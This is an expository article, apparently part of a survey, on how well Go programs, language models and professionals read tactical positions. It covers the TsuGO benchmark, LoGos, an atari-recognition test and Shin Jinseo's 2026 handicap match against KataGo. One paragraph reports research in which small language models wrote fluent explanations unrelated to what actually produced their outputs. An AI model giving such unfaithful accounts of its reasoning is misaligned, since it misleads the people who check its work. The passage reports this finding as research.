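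Cohen has not shown that such a link is necessary. Tseng and colleagues suggest other approaches, including training against many different opponents and finding ways to generate a wide variety of attacks with less computation. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so KataGo trained on only a few kinds of ring. To learn which approach works, researchers would need to test both a program that reads local fights exactly and one that trains on far more varied rings against newly trained attackers.

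## Language models on life-and-death problems

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. The Go programs in the earlier sections keep an exact copy of the board in memory. Ordinary code removes any captured stones after each trial move and restores the earlier position when the program abandons a line. A language model that reasons only in text has neither this code nor a search procedure that picks the next line to try. It has to write out its candidate moves and the opponent's replies, work out what the board looks like after each one, and keep track of which moves it has not yet tried.

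Captures make this difficult even in small problems. In the longest line of play in the row of three, Black captures White's stones at a and b by playing c, and White then plays at a again. A model that fails to account for the capture will treat a as occupied, and the rest of its analysis will be of the wrong position.

Chess researchers have met the same problem. *ChessArena* (2025) had language models play "blindfold", with only the list of moves so far. Models that reasoned at length tried to rebuild the board but mostly failed. Others took shortcuts, such as following on from their own last move. *LLM CHESS* (2025) showed models the current board but still had to list the legal moves, because the models could not play consistently without that list.

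### The TsuGO benchmark

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models solve life-and-death problems. They collected 1,500 problems from public and classical sources, including the *Xuanxuan Qijing*, and left out any whose answer depends on ko. The main test, published in August 2026, uses 600 of them, 200 at each of three levels. The easy problems suit players of about 15 to 11 kyu and take 2.8 moves to solve on average. Medium problems average 6.6 moves, and hard ones, for amateurs of 5 or 6 dan, average 11.9.

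A model may receive the position as a list of coordinates, a grid of numbers, an image, or the list combined with either the grid or the image. It must name the first move, either from four choices or without any choices given. For the wrong choices, Bai and colleagues took moves that search programs had considered and kept the three closest to the correct point.

For comparison, they ran KataGo and a program with no neural network to guide it. Sun, in *Smargo*, describes this second program, a Monte Carlo tree search written in Python specially for life-and-death problems. In the TsuGO tests it started by treating every available move as equally promising and judged positions by playing them out. Each program had 200 search steps per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves, with four choices and then on the open board:

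| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 80.0 / 65.0 | 40.0 / 21.0 | 33.0 / 19.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 52.0 / 27.8 | 28.4 / 11.0 | 34.0 / 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 32.3 / 17.0 | 26.3 / 8.3 | 33.7 / 5.3 |
| GLM-4.6V (Zhipu AI) | 31.0 / 2.4 | 23.0 / 1.0 | 28.8 / 1.8 |
| KataGo | 97 / 49 | 75 / 46 | 58 / 43 |
| Unguided search | 33 / 5 | 32 / 1 | 22 / 1 |

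Guessing among four choices is right 25% of the time, so most of the models barely beat chance on medium and hard problems. Chance is actually slightly above 25%, because a few problems offer two acceptable moves. In a sample of 300 problems that Bai and colleagues checked, 319 of the 1,200 choices were acceptable, or 26.6%.

The test included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and there appear to be no published TsuGO results for models released since. The scores therefore show what some models could do in the first half of 2026 and are a poor guide to the limits of newer ones.

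### How much of the drop is guessing

Every model in the table scores lower without the four choices. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise a good move when it is listed but cannot organise a search of their own. Part of the drop occurs simply because a lucky guess is much more likely with four choices than on an open board.

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the problems and guesses at random on the rest. Its score with four choices is then

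s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

On easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 has an s of 52%, a k of 36% and an open-board score of 27.8%. The drop to the open-board score is 8 percentage points when measured from k, compared with 24 from s. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, k is 73% on easy problems and 20% on medium ones, close to its open-board scores of 65% and 21%. On hard problems, its open-board score of 19% is higher than its k of 11%.

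The calculation is rough. The wrong choices are close to the right one and may look plausible, so a model that can't solve a problem could do worse than chance, which would make k too low. Still, the calculation suggests that the strongest model lost little by having to find its own candidate moves.

KataGo's score on the easy problems fell from 97% with four choices to 49% when it could play anywhere on the board. Guessing cannot explain this drop. KataGo's network evaluates the whole game, so it probably often preferred a move in another part of the board. *Faster to Life* altered its test positions for ELF OpenGo because of the same difficulty. Gemini-3.1-Pro's 65% on these problems is therefore not good evidence that it reads better than KataGo, which was well ahead at every level when the four choices forced it to play locally.

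The unguided program is also a poor proxy for search in general. It ran for only 200 steps, the setting in the example that comes with Sun's program, while exact solvers examine thousands of positions. Its 1% score on hard open problems reflects that low limit and is weak evidence of how far search can go.

### The form of the position, and the length of the answer

Results depend considerably on how the position is presented. On easy open problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B solved 6% from an image alone, 17% from coordinates and 24% from both together. Kimi-K2.5 solved 22%, 29% and 33% in the same three conditions. Some failures therefore occur because the model has the stones in the wrong places before it starts reading.

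Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On easy open problems given as coordinates, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 14,600 tokens per problem and solved 13%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which is not built for long reasoning, wrote about 2,800 and solved 19%. Kimi-K2.5 wrote 31,100 and solved 29%.

Some of the problems are centuries old, so the models' training data might include them and their solutions. To check for this, Bai and colleagues gave each model ten problems in their original form and again after rotating the board, mirroring it or swapping the colours. The models had to answer with a letter and no reasoning. After a half-turn, they picked the equivalent move only 60% of the time, but their accuracy rose from 26.7% to 40.0%. The test therefore gave no sign that memorised positions had inflated the scores, though ten problems per model are too few to rule this out.

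### From written reasoning to a search tree

Bai and colleagues wanted to measure how a model searches as well as whether it gets the answer. They used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to turn each piece of written reasoning into a tree:

1. The root is the starting position.
2. Each first move that the model analyses becomes a branch. A move that it only mentions does not count.
3. The replies and further moves go under the branch they belong to, in the order in which they appear in the text.
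4. Each line ends with a verdict: win, loss or unclear.

Two human experts compared 300 of these trees with the original text. They agreed with between 93% and 98% of the trees, depending on the feature they were checking. Most disagreements were over vague wording, such as "this line" where it could refer to more than one branch.

The main measure, Search Efficiency, combines three quantities from the tree. W is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. F is 1 if the model analyses the correct first move before any other, and 0 if not. R is the number of first moves it analyses before the correct one, divided by the number it analyses in all, or 1 if it never reaches the correct move. Then

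Search Efficiency = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R))

Suppose a model analyses three first moves, reaches the correct move second and devotes half its tree to it. W is 0.5, F is 0 and R is 1/3, so the score is 25 + 0 + 13.3, or 38.3.

As a baseline, a model that takes the four choices in random order and gives each the same attention would average 0.75 for W, 0.25 for F and 0.375 for R, for a score of 32.5. On medium and hard problems with four choices, every language model except Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 30 and 35. Kimi-K2.5's values on medium problems were 0.752, 0.232 and 0.355, very close to the baseline's. So on these problems, the order and length of most models' analysis had almost no relation to which move was right. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 37.3 on medium problems, 36.5 on hard ones and 47.3 on easy ones. KataGo scored 96.9 on easy problems, but its score is based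 on its share of visits rather than on text.

### What the measure rewards

Search Efficiency gives higher scores for a good first impression than for careful checking. A model that names the right move at once and considers no others scores 100. If it then gives equal space to refuting the other three choices, its score falls to 62.5. A model that refutes three wrong moves and arrives at the right one by elimination scores 17.5, even if every line it reads is correct. Elimination is a sensible way to solve the many problems whose answers look absurd.

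The measure also does not check whether the analysis is sound, so a long branch under the correct first move raises the score even if half its moves are illegal.

Bai and colleagues chose the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but when they tried four other sets, the correlation between Search Efficiency and accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. They take the high correlation as evidence that the measure captures something important. Part of the correlation is automatic, however, because a model that never analyses the correct move scores 0 for efficiency whatever the weights, and will usually get the problem wrong.

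The trees for the Gemini models come from summaries of their reasoning, because Google does not show the full text. On hard open problems, Gemini-3.1-Pro's summaries contained an average of two first moves, compared with 7.6 in Kimi-K2.5's full text. Gemini may have been more selective, or the summaries may have left out the moves it rejected, in which case its efficiency score is too high.

Even the full text may not show how a model reached its answer. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write an explanation followed by a claim that a program could check. They also trained the network's internal values during the explanation to predict the program's verdict. With KataGo as the checker, those values placed the win rate in the correct one of ten ranges 81% of the time. With computer code the figure was 98.6%, yet the explanations,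 though fluent, described algorithms unrelated to the code. These models were far smaller than the ones in TsuGO, so the experiment doesn't show how often Kimi or Gemini writes such explanations. But it does mean that a correct move after a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the explanation produced the move.

### A right first move without a full reading

TsuGO scores only the first move, and the trees suggest that the models seldom read a hard problem to the end. On hard open problems, the longest line in a model's reasoning averaged at most five steps, including the verdict, while the solutions average 11.9 moves. When a model got such a problem right, it had most likely picked a plausible point and checked it briefly, much as the 6 dan had to in the four-second experiment. A model that scores 19% on first moves could score much lower on complete solutions.

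Bai and colleagues also examined a sample of wrong answers. The most common errors included never examining the correct move, accepting a line in which the opponent replied badly, and losing track of coordinates and captured stones. Dividing effort better among candidate moves might fix the first error, but it would not help a model that has lost track of the position. Accepting a bad reply is the familiar mistake of leaving a branch out of the solution tree, in this case the opponent's better reply.

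### Training a language model on Go

The models in TsuGO are general-purpose and were probably trained on little Go. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (January 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tried to teach a language model the game while keeping its ability to do mathematics and programming. They built the model, LoGos, in two stages from Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

For the first stage, they used more than 10 million positions from human games and had KataGo list its top ten moves in each, with likely continuations and win rates. They turned these lists into text with a fixed pattern: whose turn it is, several moves with their continuations, a comparison, and the chosen move. They added 100,000 human comments on positions and a large amount of worked reasoning from mathematics and programming.

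In the second stage, the model wrote 16 answers for each position, and training made the ones that scored above average more likely. An answer earned up to 1 point for KataGo's top-ranked move, up to 0.8 for the second or third, and up to 0.6 for the rest of the top ten. Any other move in the correct format earned 0.1. A wrong win-rate estimate lowered the score slightly.

Both stages mattered. Models that skipped the first stage never reached beginner level, and a model that learned only moves in that stage, without the written comparison, stayed below 50% on the final test.

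That test has 1,000 positions, and an answer counts as correct if it is any of the candidate moves that KataGo listed:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| LoGos, larger version | 88.6% |
| LoGos, smaller version | 88.1% |
| KataGo network imitating 9 dan players | 87.8% |
| KataGo network imitating 18 kyu beginners | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level. The scores track playing strength, with a correlation of 0.92 across the models they matched against each other. But the test is a lenient measure of tactics, since a network that imitates beginners passes two thirds of it. When only one move saves a group, the second-best move on KataGo's list may lose the group and still count as correct.

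Life-and-death problems also differ from the task LoGos learned, which was to choose a good move for the whole game. Such a move may well be far from any particular fight. Bai and colleagues gave LoGos one of their easy problems by typing it into a public website. Black has to play P15 or N14, but LoGos answered R4, near the opposite edge of the board, and discussed the general position. This was a single problem, and they left LoGos out of their tables because its answers did not suit the format. It would be useful to know how LoGos does on the full set when the instructions make the local goal clear.

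LoGos's explanations were less reliable than its moves. Strong amateurs reviewed 226 answers and approved 218 of the moves. They judged the explanation correct for 121 of those 218, ambiguous for 60 and wrong for 37. In one answer, LoGos compared three opening moves, gave each a win rate of 52.3%, and chose one based on a proverb.

LoGos also had trouble keeping track of the board. It originally received only the list of moves, and its accuracy fell as games went on. In one game against a strong Go program, it led for 160 moves and lost its lead within the next 40. When Ma and colleagues retrained it with a grid of the current position alongside the moves, its accuracy stayed high beyond move 200. A grid helps less with reading, because it shows only the starting position and the model still has to work out every position after that.

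### Failing to notice a moved stone

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether the smaller LoGos could recognize atari, one of the simplest tactical facts in Go. A move gives atari if it leaves an enemy block with a single liberty, so that the player's next move can capture it. They trained the model further on 9,398 examples of named moves and then tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions. A certain move gives atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second, where one stone is in a different place and the enemy block has an extra liberty.

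The model labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs. It labelled the move atari in 72.7% of the first positions and 59.6% of the second, so the moved stone made little difference to its answers. It also did worse with larger blocks, identifying atari 69.8% of the time when the threatened block had two stones and 58.0% of the time when it had five or more.

The label was correlated with the model's evaluation of the move. In the second positions, the move is a serious mistake because the opponent can ignore it. The model's predicted win rates clearly separated this move from the correct one in only 8.7% of these positions, and in about four-fifths of those it gave the mistake the higher win rate.

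This was one small model after one particular round of training, and a larger or differently trained one might do much better. Still, a model that cannot tell one liberty from two cannot read a capturing race. A program can count liberties in a few lines of code, and Chen and colleagues suggest combining language models with programs that compute facts about the board and search for continuations.

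A language model with access to an exact solver would not have to imagine the replies itself. It would still have to specify which stones matter and where the boundary of the fight lies, as a person had to do for GoTools and Tsumego Explorer. Neither TsuGO nor the atari test measures how well language models would do this.

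## Do programs read better than people?

The question has at least four meanings, and evidence that settles one may say little about the others:

- Programs may win whole games. The evidence is a record of even games, in which neither side gets a head start.
- They may solve set problems correctly. To compare them with people, a researcher would give both the same unfamiliar problems, with a stated time limit and an agreed standard for a right answer.
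- They may prove their answers. The evidence is a solution tree that someone else can check.
- They may avoid errors that a competent amateur would not make. This takes a count over a fair sample of positions, because a few striking examples show only that such errors occur.

A program can have one of these abilities without the others. GoTools could prove the status of a corner group but could not play a game. KataGo is far stronger than any professional in even games, yet it has lost large rings of stones that, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, someone with a few months' experience might have saved.

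A program can also win without playing almost perfectly. Husna and Müller give an example from Awari, a game in which players move seeds between pits. Two programs that people had thought near-perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Presumably their opponents were not good enough to punish their mistakes.

### The match in Seoul

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, each with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first and won the other two. Shin did not want an even match, and said that nobody can now beat AI on even terms (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). He expected to be the favourite with three stones and thought two would be a reasonable challenge.

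Reports of the first game sometimes mention only the defeat, but 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) confirms that Shin had two stones then as well. The results were:

| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). It also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

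With a two-stone handicap, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move. White also gives up most of the usual compensation for moving second, and received half a point here instead of the 7.5 or so given in an even game. Computer analysis put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the second and third games, with a 99% chance of winning.

Judging by the final margins, Shin lost all of that lead in game one, 14 points of it in game two and 7 in game three. By this measure KataGo outplayed him in every game, including the two he won. The measure is a little unfair to Shin, who deliberately gave up some points to keep the position simple and might have played differently without a lead to protect.

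Some headlines omitted the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The article's opening sentence also wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine and other amateurs had already beaten it without a handicap by using rings. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) claims more narrowly that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

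The result was still a surprise. In Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says that the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at the same handicap. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. He may be much better at this kind of game than other professionals, or the conditions may have helped him, since he had hours to think and the online games allow a minute a move. Three games are too few to separate these explanations.

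KataGo's settings may have helped Shin too. The program has a handicap mode, trained through games in which one copy could search more than the other. The copy with more search learned to choose moves that the weaker copy would probably answer wrongly, even if a perfect opponent could refute them. Morse believes this mode was off, although KataGo's strange third move in game one first made him suspect it was on. The sponsors have talked about turning it on next year and letting KataGo search during Shin's turns.

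Even in its ordinary mode, KataGo is better suited to handicap games than some earlier programs. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* notes that KataGo plays to gain points when it is far behind, whereas ELF OpenGo and similar programs handle such positions badly. But gaining points is different from setting traps for a particular opponent, and a program that did both would probably have been harder for Shin to beat.

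### Did reading decide any of the games?

Game one comes closest. Shin told interviewers that KataGo's odd third move upset him. He took it as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him, played too cautiously, and then felt he had to compensate by starting a fight in the centre. His lead began to shrink after move 70 and was gone by move 102. He lost the game in that fight, but the published accounts do not show whether he misread a sequence or read it correctly and misjudged the result.

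In game two, Shin relied on memory first. He steered the lower right corner into the flying knife, a long standard sequence that lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. The sequence would have been very hard to work out during a game, but he had already studied the right answers with KataGo, so playing it took him almost no effort. It also left less of the board where something could go wrong.

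The danger came later, when Shin attacked a large white group in the centre. His cut at move 160 complicated the position, raising his lead from 6 points to 8 but lowering his estimated chance of winning from 99% to 98%. KataGo counterattacked, Shin's chance fell as low as 89%, and he said afterwards that at one point he thought he was going to lose. He then found the right order of moves and kept enough of his lead to win. Exact reading probably saved the game for him, although nothing in the reports suggests that he won by killing the group.

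Game three had no comparable fight. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the game as a contest over territory, in which Shin attacked from move 80, built strength between the top and the centre, and turned that strength into points. He had planned to avoid fighting. The ring weakness played no part in any of the games.

Morse thinks that Shin read better than KataGo in all three games and that KataGo's advantage lies in judgement. For example, Shin might read out two lines and find himself seven to nine points ahead in both, but have no reliable way to tell which is better. KataGo's network is much better at that comparison.

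This would reverse the usual picture of computers, and it fits what we know about how KataGo works. Its network gives an unusually good estimate at the end of each line, but its search is selective and can miss things. However, Morse gives no count of positions that Shin read correctly and KataGo did not. He also says that a person who fights an AI has usually lost already, which is odd if the person reads better. Both claims may be true, because a fight tests judgement as well as reading. The player must still compare the positions that the fight might lead to.

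Programs may also benefit from their opponents' fear. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program ignores a group that looks unsafe, a human opponent tends to assume the program has an answer ready. The opponent may then avoid an attack without reading it out. So a player's reluctance to fight KataGo does not necessarily mean the player would lose the fight.

### A group that programs rated as safe

The best-known example in the other direction comes from a game on 19 June between Ueno Asami and Fujisawa Rina, two of Japan's leading women professionals. The original discussion is an online post by a user called countingtls. At move 159, Ueno, playing Black, cut off two white stones near the top of the board. The cut was strong because a larger white group in the centre was also in danger.

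After a short search, the programs rated the cut as a blunder. They needed more than 10,000 search steps to rate it as a very good move, and millions to detect that the central group was in trouble. countingtls reports the same misjudgement in programs including KataGo and the Chinese engine Golaxy, and thinks most human players could judge the position.

The trap is a shortage of liberties. The programs recommended that White fight on with a move that took a liberty from White's own group. Black could then attack until part of the group was about to be captured. If White connected that part to the rest, the whole group would have too few liberties and Black would capture all of it. White's best choice, which Fujisawa played, was to capture three black stones immediately, making the group safe, and give up the two stones at the top.

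Millions of steps is far more than a program usually gets in a game. At the speed Wang and colleagues reported for a good home computer, four such computers would complete fewer than about 220,000 steps in 20 seconds. Speeds vary with the network and the hardware, but a program playing under the Seoul time limit could easily have found the cut and still missed the threat to the group.

Even so, this is an anecdote. The post does not give the networks or settings, so nobody can repeat the test exactly, and a newer network might do better. The example is also less flattering to the human players than it first seems, because Fujisawa could have saved the two white stones earlier and instead allowed the cut. countingtls is relying partly on memory for who read out the full sequence, naming the commentator that day and, less certainly, Fujisawa.

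The examples that reach the public, like this one, are also a biased sample. Morse says that members of an online computer Go group are eager to see positions in which KataGo misreads life and death, because they can use them for training. Such positions are usually very complicated. A professional's misreading that KataGo would have caught is much less interesting, so a collection of memorable mistakes will make programs look worse than they are.

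People who think a program has misread a position are sometimes wrong. While studying a game that KataGo played against itself, Morse thought one side had overlooked a clever tactical move about 50 moves later. The person who had run the game checked the program's records and found that KataGo had seen the move. It had allowed it because every alternative also seemed to lose, and this option was the most complicated. A program's move should count as an error that an amateur would avoid only if someone shows, by exact search or at least by playing it out, that the move fails.

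### The same problems for both

Set problems would be a cleaner test than games, because they leave out the opening, the handicap and most of the judgement about territory. But the available results for people and programs are not directly comparable.

KataGo scored 58% on the hard four-choice TsuGO problems, but there is no human score to compare this with. The problems are graded for players of 5 or 6 dan. That grade doesn't measure how many of those players would solve them, so we can't tell whether 58% is better or worse than a typical player at that level would score. KataGo might also score much higher with a longer search.

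Yoshikawa and Saito's four-second experiment measured people's first impressions, so it does not show how often a professional would be right after five minutes.

Solving times are just as hard to compare. The solver with stored patterns averaged 34 seconds on problems from Cho's dictionary, not counting the 23 it failed to solve. A strong amateur should need a few minutes for the advanced problems in Cho's encyclopedia. However, a player can stop as soon as the result seems clear, while Shih and colleagues require a full proof from the solver.

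Exact solvers are better than people at proving the answer in positions that suit them. Players almost never write out a complete solution tree, and solvers have found mistakes in books by professionals. KataGo does not produce such proofs either, but it can tackle positions like Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which an ordinary solver could not attempt.

None of these tests gave players and a current KataGo network the same problems under the same conditions, so they cannot show whether people or KataGo read set problems more accurately, or whether the problems people find hardest are also hardest for KataGo.

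A fair test would adjust the score so that the group's survival decided the winner, because KataGo plays to win the whole game. Wu did much the same when training it on Problem 120. The problems would have to be new to both sides, since a professional may have memorised a classical collection and KataGo may have trained on it. The test should also continue after the first move, with an exact solver choosing replies that punish any mistake. It should include ordinary positions as well as composed ones, because the positions that mislead a program trained on its own games may differ from those composed to mislead people.
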